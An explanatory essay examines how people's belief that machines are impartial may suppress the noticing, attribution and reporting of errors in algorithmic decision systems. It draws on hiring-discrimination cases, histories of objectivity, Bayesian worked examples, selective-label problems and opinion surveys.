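# How the belief that machines are neutral affects whether AI errors are noticed and corrected

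## What it means to think a machine neutral, and how an error gets corrected

Perceived neutrality is the belief that a machine decides without motive, favour or emotion. Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use software to score or sort people, and the companies that build AI models rely partly on the public to report what goes wrong after release. All of these systems make errors. Somebody has to suspect an error before anyone can correct it, and a person who thinks the machine has no reason to be unfair may not suspect one. It is hard to tell whether the belief has this effect, because much of the research measures people's trust in machines, or their reliance on them, rather than the belief itself.

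A woman over 55 applied online to teach English to students in China for iTutorGroup, and the company's software rejected her application at once. HR Dive reported that she applied again about a day later with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and iTutorGroup offered her an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2022), later charged the company with programming its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The agency said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. The company denied the allegations but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.

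Suppose that one of the others, a man of 61, reads his rejection, assumes that a program measured his application against a fixed standard, and looks for work elsewhere without asking why he was rejected. The EEOC's announcements don't describe what the real applicants thought of the software, and people also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to machines, since complaining takes time and a rejection seldom comes with grounds that anyone could dispute. His assumption is understandable, because the software had no motive, felt nothing, and treated every man of 61 alike. According to the EEOC, the prejudice was in the rule that people had written into the software.

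### The belief and its neighbours

People can see a machine as neutral in one way but not in another. Researchers have most directly described the belief that machines have no motives. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on advice from chatbots, cites a finding that people see less self-interest and ill intent behind algorithmic decisions than behind human ones. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes the same contrast, saying that the public sees people with power as carrying a "baggage" of relationships and interests that AI systems don't have.

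Absence of favour is more a matter of procedure, of applying the same rule to everybody. The historian Theodore Porter, in an interview for Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, described such rule-following as a form of political order in which nobody can "get special treatment". People disagree about whether the absence of emotion is a merit. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) draws on a survey of opinions about AI in legal disputes. One respondent praised AI's "incorruptibility", while another complained that it "receives no information about emotions" and cannot tell whether someone is lying. Both see AI as detached from human feeling, but the second considers this a fault.

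Believing that a machine is neutral is different from believing that it is accurate. People trust a lottery to be impartial without thinking that it picks the best candidate. A shopper may find that an online store's program predicts their tastes very well and still be sure that the store built it to push its own brands.

Trust is broader and vaguer than either. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) lists perceived competence, benevolence, comprehensibility and responsiveness among the factors that trust in automation depends on. Perceived neutrality includes the belief that a machine has no motives, and benevolence is a motive. A patient who trusts a health app because it seems to wish them well therefore doesn't see it as fully neutral, and may have no opinion on whether its diagnoses are right.

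Automation bias is the behaviour of following a machine's output, or failing to look further, when other available information shows that the output is wrong. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the term more loosely, for a tendency to believe computers or follow their advice, and describes pressures to comply that don't require a belief in neutrality. The person who must approve a program's decision may lack the time, context or skill to do more than "rubber stamp" it, or may follow the computer to carry less of the responsibility. A nurse at the end of a double shift who accepts a wrong dose from the software when the right one is on the chart shows automation bias, even if the nurse considers the software unreliable and suspects that the hospital bought it to save money.

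Algorithm aversion, by contrast, means preferring a human judge to a machine that performs as well or better, especially after seeing the machine err. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, people often do this even when they know that the algorithm is more accurate and when the choice costs them money. A sales manager who drops a forecasting program after one bad quarter, even though its record is still better than the manager's own, can show this aversion without ever considering whether the program is impartial. Believing that a machine is neutral can even increase the aversion. A defendant who thinks a risk-scoring program is completely impartial may want a judge for that reason, hoping for mercy.

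Surveys about trust and experiments that count how often doctors take a program's advice therefore do not measure whether people think a machine is neutral. They may be evidence about that belief, but only with a further argument about why people trusted the machine or followed its advice.

### From mechanical objectivity to the machine heuristic

The belief that machines are neutral is older than computers. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces an early form of it through scientific atlases, the picture books from which anatomists, botanists and astronomers learned what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers chose a typical or ideal specimen and took pride in the judgement this required. In the second half of the nineteenth century, their successors came to distrust that judgement. They feared that scientists would draw what their theories led them to expect,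 so they turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. Daston and Galison call the new ideal mechanical objectivity. Machines were valued for their "freedom from will" and because they had no theories to influence the picture.

Mechanical objectivity differed from accuracy. The older atlas makers were fanatical about accuracy but did not care about mechanical objectivity, and the two aims later conflicted because an untouched image keeps every accidental flaw of the specimen. In their later book, *Objectivity*, Daston and Galison (2007) set the ideal beside two alternatives, truth to nature and trained judgement. In their earlier essay, they observe that the modern word "objectivity" covers empirical reliability, correct procedure and emotional detachment, which have separate histories and which nobody ever properly joined. This helps to explain why present-day talk about algorithms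 is so ambiguous, since a person who calls a program objective could mean any of the three.

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, sets aside the use of "objective" to mean "true" and argues that professions adopt impersonal rules when others distrust them. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and canals. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its figures, and under that pressure the Corps had to spell out its methods and give up much of its discretion. Economists who later took over such calculations enjoyed, in Porter's words, "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", meaning that people accepted their numbers because the numbers seemed to leave no room for choice. Yet the agencies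 still had discretion in choosing the rules. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, each following its own cost-benefit rules, reached contradictory results.

If Porter is right, the appeal of a neutral procedure depends heavily on how little people trust the human alternative. The belief that machines are neutral should then vary from one institution to another rather than stay fixed.

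Communication researchers named the present-day version of this belief the machine heuristic. It is a mental shortcut, roughly "a machine did it, so it was done well", and fairness is one of several qualities that people assume. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) used three surveys to build a scale for measuring it. They drew up candidate items from 270 people's answers to open-ended questions and from their own analysis of the concept. Another 448 people responded to those items, which the researchers sorted using exploratory factor analysis, a method that finds the answers that rise and fall together. They then checked whether the same structure held in a third sample of 411 people.

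The scale has seven items that measure how strongly a person holds the heuristic. Six sets of descriptive labels for machines accompany it: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Yang and Sundar treat the labels as formative indicators, meaning that they make up the heuristic rather than result from it, so they need not occur together as effects of a single cause should. Someone who thinks machines are expert and efficient, but has never considered whether they are fair, may still score high. Of the six, "fair" is closest to perceived neutrality and "expert" is closest to belief in accuracy. "Rigid" may describe how applying the same rule to everyone looks to a person who wanted an exception.

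A recent experiment shows how hard it is in practice to separate perceived objectivity from perceived accuracy. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet, accurate or inaccurate, on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly rated the source as both more objective and more accurate. Whether the profile was labelled human or AI made no significant difference in the sample as a whole. A difference appeared only among strong endorsers, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. The study measured participants' endorsement of the heuristic but did not manipulate it, so it cannot show that the heuristic caused the ratings. Some people may give high ratings to journalists and bots alike.

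### Equal treatment, unequal results

A program can apply one rule to everyone, without any motive, and still refuse one group far more often than another. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) calls the opposite assumption a "myth of impartiality". One cause of the skew is the training data, the past cases from which a program derives its rule. If recruiters used to pass over older applicants, a program fitted to their choices will do the same. Deleting the date of birth has limited effect, because the year of graduation gives nearly the same information and so serves as a proxy variable. Another cause is the developers' choice of target, the quantity that the program predicts. An employer with no good measure of teaching may instead predict how many years a tutor will stay, which lowers the score of anyone near retirement, however well they teach. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) finds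 similar choices even in plain measurement, because whoever installs air-quality sensors in a city must decide whether to put them in parks or on streets, and the data depend on that decision.

People usually picture isolated errors, which are single wrong outputs that someone can recognise from the case itself, as when a program rejects an applicant for lacking a certificate that is plainly attached. A systematic error is a skew, such as unequal refusal rates, that shows only when somebody compares many cases. If a program refuses 60 per cent of younger applicants and 75 per cent of equally qualified older ones, it turns away 750 of every 1,000 older applicants, 150 more than it would at the younger group's rate. All 750 receive the same letter, and nothing in any one file shows which 150 would otherwise have been accepted.

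The alleged iTutorGroup rule was systematic too, and one applicant could expose it only because it rejected every woman over 55. Two applications that differed only in age were enough to reveal it. If the rule had instead taken a few points off older women's scores, both applications would often have received the same answer.

British actuaries long ago resisted state-imposed rules of calculation, arguing that uniform rules might yield "uniform errors", according to a passage by Porter quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024). The same risk arises when a single program replaces twenty recruiters. The recruiters have different prejudices, some of which offset one another, whereas the program repeats the same mistake in every office that uses it.

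### The correction chain

The correction chain is the series of steps from an error to its repair: someone notices the error, attributes it to the system and reports it, and then someone investigates and fixes the fault. The iTutorGroup applicant completed the first part almost alone. Her second application established that the system was responsible, because it changed only one fact. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she then complained to the EEOC, which tried conciliation and sued when that failed. The case settled about three years after the rejections. By then iTutorGroup had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so there was no running system to fix. The settlement forbids the company to ask for birth dates and requires it to interview the rejected applicants if it resumes hiring there.

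Few people can tell so clearly what caused a refusal. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) reports one plaintiff's allegation that screening software from Workday, a large vendor, blocked applications to more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered them. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. To qualify, they must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. In November 2026, Workday told the court there was no evidence of this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also argued that employers made the decisions and that each customer turns on and configures the features. Applicants cannot see which features an employer has turned on or how it has configured them.

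People who notice a fault in a released system need a feedback channel, which is any route by which information about the fault reaches someone able to change the system. A channel can exist officially without passing on any information. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to carry out and publish bias audits, as *Null Compliance* (2024) describes. An audit is a structured test of a system for error or bias, done by its owner, a hired firm or an outsider. When Columbia News Service asked the city about complaints under the law, a spokesperson said there had been none. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller later judged enforcement "ineffective" and faulted the handling of complaints. The lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the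 tools work well.

Three groups can break the chain, and perceived neutrality could affect each of them differently:

- **Decision subjects** are the applicants, patients or defendants about whom the system decides. They know their own circumstances and nobody else's result. One who believes in the machine's neutrality may blame their own record. Lack of anger may also keep them quiet, given the "algorithmic outrage deficit", the finding that people are less angry at discrimination by an algorithm than at the same discrimination by a person.
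- **Operators**, such as doctors, recruiters and judges, receive the output and may override it. They see many cases, but one at a time, and in trials with deliberately wrong advice researchers have tested how often they catch an error.
- **Organisations** hold the pooled records and control the budget for repairs. Managers who think the software impartial may see no reason to pay for an audit, or may treat an accusation of bias as a misunderstanding.

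An error is corrected only if every step succeeds, so small losses at each step compound. The belief should also hinder the correction of systematic errors more than isolated ones. An applicant can report that the program overlooked a certificate and still think it impartial, since an impartial machine can make mistakes. But reporting that the program consistently favors some applicants means denying that it is neutral, and someone who believes it is neutral has little reason to gather the cases that would reveal such a pattern. However, software is easier to test than people in one respect. An auditor with access can run the same thousand applications twice, changing only the ages, whereas a human recruiter would remember the first round.

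## A model of how the belief changes which errors are reported

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, to work out how the belief that machines are neutral would affect people who otherwise reason well. The worked examples below cover an operator, a decision subject and the whole correction chain. Their percentages are illustrative, and different percentages would give larger or smaller effects.

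### An operator who disagrees with the machine

A radiologist decides whether an X-ray shows pneumonia and then sees a program's answer. The radiologist errs on 20% of images and believes the program errs on 5%. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so the program is no more likely to err on images the radiologist gets wrong than on the rest.

When the program and the radiologist disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that only the program is wrong is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, and the chance that only the radiologist is wrong is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. They therefore disagree in 23% of cases, and when they do, the radiologist should estimate a 0.04/0.23, or about 17%, chance that the program is at fault. In general, if the machine errs at rate *m* and the human at rate *h*, the chance that the machine is at fault in a disagreement is *m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1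 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]. If the program really errs on 15% of images, that chance is 0.12/0.29, or about 41%.

Suppose that the burden of a second look is a quarter of the harm from an uncaught error, so that checking a disagreement is worthwhile when the program has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. The radiologist who believes the 5% figure doesn't check, but one who knows the true rate does. Checking becomes worthwhile at a believed overall error rate of about 7.7%. In 1,000 images the program makes 150 errors, and in 120 of them the radiologist's first reading was right. The radiologist who believes the 5% figure accepts the program's answer in all 120. An observer would record automation bias, although the radiologist reasoned correctly from a false premise.

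That premise concerns accuracy, so perceived neutrality matters here only if it lowers the error rate the operator expects, as it might for someone who thinks most mistakes come from tiredness or prejudice.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, assumes a similar relation in a model of people who judge claims with an AI assistant's help. In the model, people are less likely to check the evidence when the assistant seems more reliable or checking takes more effort, and more likely to check when they are more confident in their own judgement. Trattner simulated the model but did not test it on people, so it defines the assumed relation precisely but does not confirm it.

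### Shared mistakes and unknown error rates

Independence is a doubtful assumption, since a radiologist and a program may well both misread the same blurred image. Suppose both are wrong on 10% of images, instead of the 3% that independence implies, while their separate error rates stay at 20% for the radiologist and 15% for the program. The correct probability that the program is wrong when the two disagree then drops from 41% to 33%. Checking is still worthwhile, but only 50 of the program's 150 errors in 1,000 images now produce a disagreement. In the other 100 cases, the radiologist makes the same mistake, so the program's answer seems to be confirmed.

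In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how 227 professional radiologists handle this overlap. The radiologists estimated the probability of chest conditions with and without predictions from a program that was more accurate than 78% of them. The researchers then fitted an equation with one weight for the program's information and another for the radiologist's own. For a perfect reasoner, both weights would equal 1. In the version that fitted best, the radiologists treated the program's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same X-ray. They also gave the program's information too little weight relative to their own. The predictions improved their diagnoses when the program was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain, so there was no gain on average.

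Only 16% of these radiologists thought the program was inaccurate. People can therefore think well of a machine without deferring to it, and the operator in the example may be more compliant than many real professionals. The experiment measured diagnostic probabilities, not beliefs about impartiality.

The example also contrasts the believer with an operator who knows the true error rate, but it is not obvious how anyone would learn it. In Trattner's model, people start from a stated reliability and average it with the share of verdicts that prove right. Suppose the stated figure is 95% and counts for as much as 20 observed verdicts. If 34 of the next 40 verdicts prove right, the estimate falls to (19 + 34)/60, or about 88%. This implies an error rate of 12%, which is high enough for the radiologist to start checking. But Trattner's learners receive a correct explanation after every claim.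 A radiologist who never checks may get no such feedback and continue to believe the error rate is 5%.

The number of disagreements is only a weak clue. Disagreements would occur in 29% of cases instead of the expected 23%, but the radiologist could explain the excess equally well by assuming their own error rate was 27%.

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse a supervisor who learns whether the machine was right only after deciding to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. They show that the supervisor may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever dismissing it, or may wrongly conclude that the machine is better. In the lie-detection experiment of *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants on average initially overestimated the accuracy of AI advisers of low and medium quality.

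*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of loss, because figures on how often operators follow a machine cannot separate them. One comes from following the machine's advice too often or too seldom, and the other from being unable to tell which cases call for following it.

### An applicant who receives one refusal

A refused applicant has less evidence to go on than a radiologist, and the belief at issue here is that the decision-maker is neutral. Suppose a fair process refuses 30% of qualified applicants, while a biased one refuses 45% of qualified applicants from a certain group. A qualified member of that group thinks there is a 30% chance that a human recruiter is biased, applies, and is refused. The applicant's suspicion should rise to (0.30 × 0.45) / (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.135/0.345, or about 39%. If a machine decides instead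 and the applicant's initial suspicion is only 5%, it should rise to 0.0225/0.3075, or about 7%.

The refusal is equally strong evidence in both cases, since it is 1.5 times as likely under bias as under fairness. Because that is weak evidence, most of the gap between 39% and 7% existed before the letter arrived. The calculation assumes that people suspect machines less than they suspect humans. Their low suspicion of machines may be accurate, but if they underestimate how often machines are biased, the calculation shows that a single refusal will do little to correct them.

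A refusal is even weaker evidence when applicants doubt that they are qualified. If an applicant sees only a 50% chance that they are qualified and expects either process to refuse 90% of unqualified people, a refusal would raise their suspicion of a human from 30% to about 33%, and of a machine from 5% to under 6%.

Repeated refusals give an applicant more reason for suspicion when the decisions are independent. Three independent refusals in a row from the same kind of process would raise suspicion of a human above 50%, while it would take eight for a machine. But refusals from employers that use similar software may not be independent. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that people who had submitted between 2 and 13 applications were considerably more likely to get the same outcome every time than under the study's baseline. If a program would always give the same file the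 same answer, an eighth refusal adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

### How losses at each step combine

Each percentage in the chain below applies to the errors that remain after the previous step. In the right-hand column, believing the system is neutral makes people somewhat less likely to notice an error, blame the system for it and report it.

| Step | Without the belief | With the belief |
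|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed | 40%, leaving 400 | 30%, leaving 300 |
| Attributed to the system | 50%, leaving 200 | 35%, leaving 105 |
| Reported | 20%, leaving 40 | 15%, leaving about 16 |

Reports fall by about 60%, even though no single rate falls by more than 30%. An organisation that counts complaints would read this as improvement, because cutting its errors from 1,000 to about 390 would produce the same drop.

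City governments have the same difficulty with fallen trees and power lines. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) addresses it by using duplicate reports. When several residents report the same fallen tree, the rate of further reports shows how readily people there report problems. In data from New York and Chicago, residents of some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as those in others. The method works poorly for hiring or lending, where usually only one person can report a wrongful refusal.

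Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, instead test whether a group's share of the reports exceeds its share of the people whom the system handles. Suppose a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of applicants, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average. Its true rate of harm must then be at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The researchers tried this on 2019 mortgage data from three of the largest US lenders. They simulated reports from refused applicants and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. When the applicants in the best financial health were the most likely to report, the researchers' preferred method needed an average of 638 reports to flag a first group at the lowest threshold and more than 16,000 at the highest.

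If perceived neutrality reduced everyone's reporting equally, such a test would take longer but would still work. The test could fail if the belief reduced the harmed group's reporting more than other groups'. A group that suffers 1.5 times the average rate of harm, but reports at two-thirds of the average rate, sends the same share of reports as one would expect if the system were fair.

### When an error comes as a surprise

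The same high opinion of machines can also lead to the opposite prediction. Suppose that a sound program overlooks a plainly attached certificate in 0.1% of cases and a defective one does so in 10%. A user who thought the program 5% likely to be defective should raise that figure to 84% after seeing it make this mistake once. A careful clerk might make the same mistake 5% of the time and a careless one 10%, so someone who thought the clerk 30% likely to be careless should raise that figure only to 46%. The program's user has more reason to report the mistake, because a sound program would almost never make it.

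The effect on the number of reports could be large. If believers still notice only 30% of errors, but attribute 80% of those to the system and report 30% of the ones they attribute to it, 1,000 errors lead to 72 reports, compared with 40 without the belief. However, expecting perfection is a belief about accuracy, not neutrality.

Evidence is mixed on whether people are surprised when an AI fails at tasks that are easy for humans. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people treat such failures as highly informative. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that these failures did not reduce use significantly more than failures on hard tasks did. Neither result concerns reporting, and a disappointed user may stop using the tool without telling anyone.

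A researcher could test the two predictions separately by planting a known number of errors in a system's output, some isolated and some forming a skew. Participants would first rate the system's impartiality and accuracy separately, and the researcher would then record which errors they noticed, blamed on the system and reported. If the belief suppresses reports, the participants who think the system most impartial should notice fewer of the planted errors and report a smaller share of those they notice. If surprise matters more, the participants who think the system most accurate should report a larger share of the obvious slips than sceptics do. Surprise doesn't help people detect a skew, because no single case looks odd. Both predictions could therefore be right, with believers reporting more slips and fewer skews.

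The timing of reports would also help distinguish surprise from suppression. If surprise drives reporting, reports should start high and fall as users get used to errors. If the belief suppresses reporting, reports should start low and rise once publicity about errors has weakened the belief. Complaint totals from a real system cannot distinguish the two without an estimate of how many errors the system was making at the time.

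### Errors that leave no record

Some errors stay hidden whatever people believe about machines. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes how this happens in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a program tries to predict, and here the judge's decision determines which cases have one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school admissions, hiring and healthcare among the other settings with this problem.

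A dataset can lack outcomes for most of its cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to the online lender LendingClub. Of these, 53,367 led to loans, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. The other 337,277 applications, 86% of the total, did not lead to loans, so the records cannot show how many of these applicants would have repaid.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a microlending company. If loan officers approved someone a program would have rejected, repayment records showed which decision was right, but if they rejected someone the program would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. D'Amour notes that the observable errors mostly cost the lender money, while the unobservable ones harm the applicant.

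An evaluator can still put limits on the effect of the missing outcomes. Suppose that 10% of all applicants are people whom the officers refused and the program would have accepted. If all of them would have repaid, the officers were wrong in every one of these cases and the program in none, and if all would have defaulted, the reverse is true. When both kinds of error count equally, the difference between the officers' and the program's error rates could fall anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide, and more records of the same kind won't narrow it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers where a judge may have acted on unrecorded information.

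Unequal refusal rates are easier to detect than mistaken refusals. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that comparing acceptance rates requires no data on outcomes. Showing that refusals were mistaken does require that data, and measuring disparities only among accepted people misses any among the rejected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers misrepresented how accurate and fair lending algorithms were for all applicants.

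Some studies have partly remedied this problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences between judges, since a lenient judge releases some people whom a stricter judge would have detained, and their outcomes can then be observed. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomised whether judges received a risk tool's recommendations, which allows an exact comparison of judges with and without the tool. The recommendations did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate. In radiology, Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by having five specialists read all 324 cases, so every case had a verdict, whether or not the patient had received further tests.

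A lender has no such panel, but it could grant a small random share of the loans it would normally refuse and accept some extra defaults. Without such a trial, the lender may learn of a wrongful refusal only if the applicant complains.

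## Surveys of who thinks machines are impartial

Whether a refused applicant complains depends partly on how suspicious they were before applying. In the earlier worked example, the applicant thought there was a 30% chance that a human recruiter was biased, but only a 5% chance that a machine was. Surveys can help check whether people suspect machines less, but pollsters rarely ask whether a machine decides without motive, favour or emotion. They ask instead whether people like AI, would accept its decisions, think those decisions are fair or expect them to be discriminatory. A person can answer some of these questions favourably and others unfavourably without contradicting themselves.

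### What national polls ask

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026, all based on random samples, and finds more negative than positive views of AI in each. The size of the gap depended on the wording. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% of people said they were more concerned than excited, 9% said they were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in September 2026 said AI was developing too quickly.

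These questions do not concern impartiality. A truck driver who expects AI to take his job may still believe that it has no favourites.

Questions about particular decisions come closer to measuring belief in impartiality. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 US adults, using a sample of volunteers weighted to match the population. The questions covered parole, hiring, lending, college places and who gets a medical procedure first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision, and roughly half (45% to 54%) wanted AI to play no part. People were somewhat more willing to let it assist, with 34% accepting this for hiring and 26% for parole. All of these figures measure acceptance, and people may reject even a machine they think impartial. For example, a defendant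 may prefer a human judge in the hope of mercy.

The Rutgers researchers also asked about confidence in AI to act in the public interest, which is closer to a question about motive. Overall confidence stayed at about 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Because the two parties nearly swapped levels of confidence, the answers probably reflect opinions of the politicians and companies associated with AI as well as of the machines.

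For its *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), Consumer Reports asked Americans whether financial companies' use of AI would reduce bias and discrimination, increase it or make no difference. The largest group, 39%, said they were unsure. Many people may therefore have no settled belief about whether lending software is impartial, and may form one only when a lender refuses them or a pollster asks them.

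Voss (2026), in *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias*, reports a May 2026 survey in which 75% of US adults favoured making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions on jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The Leadership Conference, the civil rights coalition behind the survey, adds that 66% supported testing such systems for racial and gender bias before use, and that support extended across racial groups and parties. People can want these safeguards without being sure that the systems are biased, but the result suggests that few Americans regard bias in a machine as impossible.

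In Pew's 2018 survey, differences between racial groups depended on the type of decision. Black respondents were more likely than White respondents (61% to 49%) to think that a criminal risk score would be unfair to people in parole hearings, but also more likely (45% to 25%) to think that a personal finance score using many types of consumer data would be fair to consumers. These answers predate ChatGPT and are no guide to present opinion.

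### Fairness ratings and the human alternative

Researchers who ask people to rate the fairness of a procedure usually describe the procedure in detail. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, gave 1,598 US participants short descriptions of decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. In one version, an official decided alone. In a second, the official consulted a computer's analysis but always made their own as well. In a third, the official usually relied on the computer, and in a fourth, the computer decided and nobody could override it.

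Participants rated the computer deciding alone as the least fair, and the official who always made a separate analysis as the fairest. They rated the other two versions about equally. The ratings were partly explained by how accurate people thought each procedure was, so people may have given the computer a low fairness score because they expected it to make more mistakes, or because they objected to a decision that nobody could reverse, rather than because they thought it was prejudiced.

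Other studies have found the opposite preference where people had a specific reason to distrust the human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer for traffic control after seeing a picture suggesting that a city's police department had few Black officers. In a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues, students rated a university admissions algorithm as fairer and less biased than a human committee. These results are consistent with Porter's argument that impersonal rules appeal most where people distrust those who would otherwise decide.

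Appearing impartial seems to be less of an advantage for machines in medicine. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) reviews research by Longoni and colleagues in which consumers strongly preferred human healthcare providers to automated ones, partly because they feared an automated provider would overlook what was unique about them. They were objecting to being treated like everyone else, but treating everyone alike is what makes a machine seem impartial. Longoni and colleagues left open whether patients would prefer a machine when they had to disclose something stigmatised.

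### Choosing the machine to avoid a prejudiced person

People can distrust AI in general and still believe it is less prejudiced than a person, because only the second view compares AI with people. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that hiring software will discriminate against her and a 35% chance that a male manager will. She distrusts both and would tell a pollster that she worries about AI, but she would still choose the software.

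Across seven studies, Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, found that people tended to assume algorithms discriminate less than humans do, because they considered algorithms more accurate and less emotional. People were also more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought they might face discrimination. The belief that a program is fair could last longer in people who hold it because they think the program has no feelings, since an obvious mistake is evidence against its accuracy but not evidence that it has feelings.

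Pethig and Kroenung studied how women choose between an algorithm and a human evaluator. Their three studies had 1,107 participants, 528 of them women. In the first, they offered unemployed job seekers a 50-cent bonus if an evaluator gave them a better chance of finding a job within six months than another, randomly chosen participant. Participants could choose an algorithm or a research assistant as the evaluator, and the researchers varied whether the assistant was a man or a woman. Among the 76 women, 66% chose the algorithm over a man, but only 39% chose it over a woman. The 42 men mostly chose the algorithm in either case. The researchers did not actually evaluate anyone and paid every participant the bonus.

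The second study asked people to imagine applying for their dream job. Of 164 women, 46% chose the algorithm over a man and 25% chose it over a woman, so a small majority preferred the human even when he was a man. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it appears, because the difference was not statistically significant in the first batch of data, which included 119 women, and Pethig and Kroenung then recruited 200 more participants. Adding people after looking at a result makes a chance finding more likely, although the researchers disclosed this and the first study had found a similar gap.

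In both studies, the women chose the evaluator they thought would give them the best chance, which was not necessarily the one they considered most impartial. Some who chose a woman may have hoped for sympathy. The third study therefore measured perceived objectivity directly. Participants rated how "rational and objective" they expected the human's and the algorithm's judgements to be, including how far each would be based on logical analysis, and the researchers subtracted one score from the other. They concluded that this difference helped to explain why women preferred an algorithm to a man. However, participants gave these ratings after stating their preference, so some may have adjusted them to justify it. The scale also measured logic more than motive or favouritism.

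These findings matter for correcting errors because the people with most reason to fear human prejudice may also be the readiest to trust a machine. If that trust persists after a rejection, a woman rejected by a biased program may be slower than a man to suspect it. A test that compares groups' shares of complaints, such as Dai and colleagues' test, would then underestimate the harm to women. Neither Jago and Laurin nor Pethig and Kroenung tested whether trust has this effect, and Pew's parole figures give reason not to assume it does for every group or kind of decision.

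### How the order of questions changes the answer

If the belief that machines are impartial depends on comparing them with humans, prompting that comparison should change the belief. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a test of this by Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues. In a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries, they asked respondents to judge their likelihood of facing discrimination in public-sector hiring if AI made the selection and if human recruiters did. A random half answered about AI first, and the rest about humans first.

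People who had just thought about human recruiters judged AI more favourably, and people who had first considered AI were more critical of human recruiters. Every respondent judged the same two descriptions, so the shift came entirely from what they had in mind when they answered. The question was about discrimination against the respondent, so it measures perceived neutrality more closely than most polls do, but it does not distinguish discrimination caused by prejudice from discrimination caused by a skewed rule.

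The starting suspicion in the applicant example can therefore vary. An employer that introduces its screening software as a cure for recruiters' prejudice is acting much like a survey that asks about humans first. Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI might dwell on human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair.

### Consistency and empathy in an AI judge

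The Exeter respondents had to guess what the AI was like. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (2025) reports an experiment that described the AI to participants. Between 2021 and 2023, 793 students in Zurich and Lucerne read about an AI that decides, without human intervention, whether to convict someone of an assault causing minor injury. The descriptions varied in whether the AI always reached the same decision when the course of events was the same, and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. Most students read all four combinations and rated how permissible it was to use each AI.

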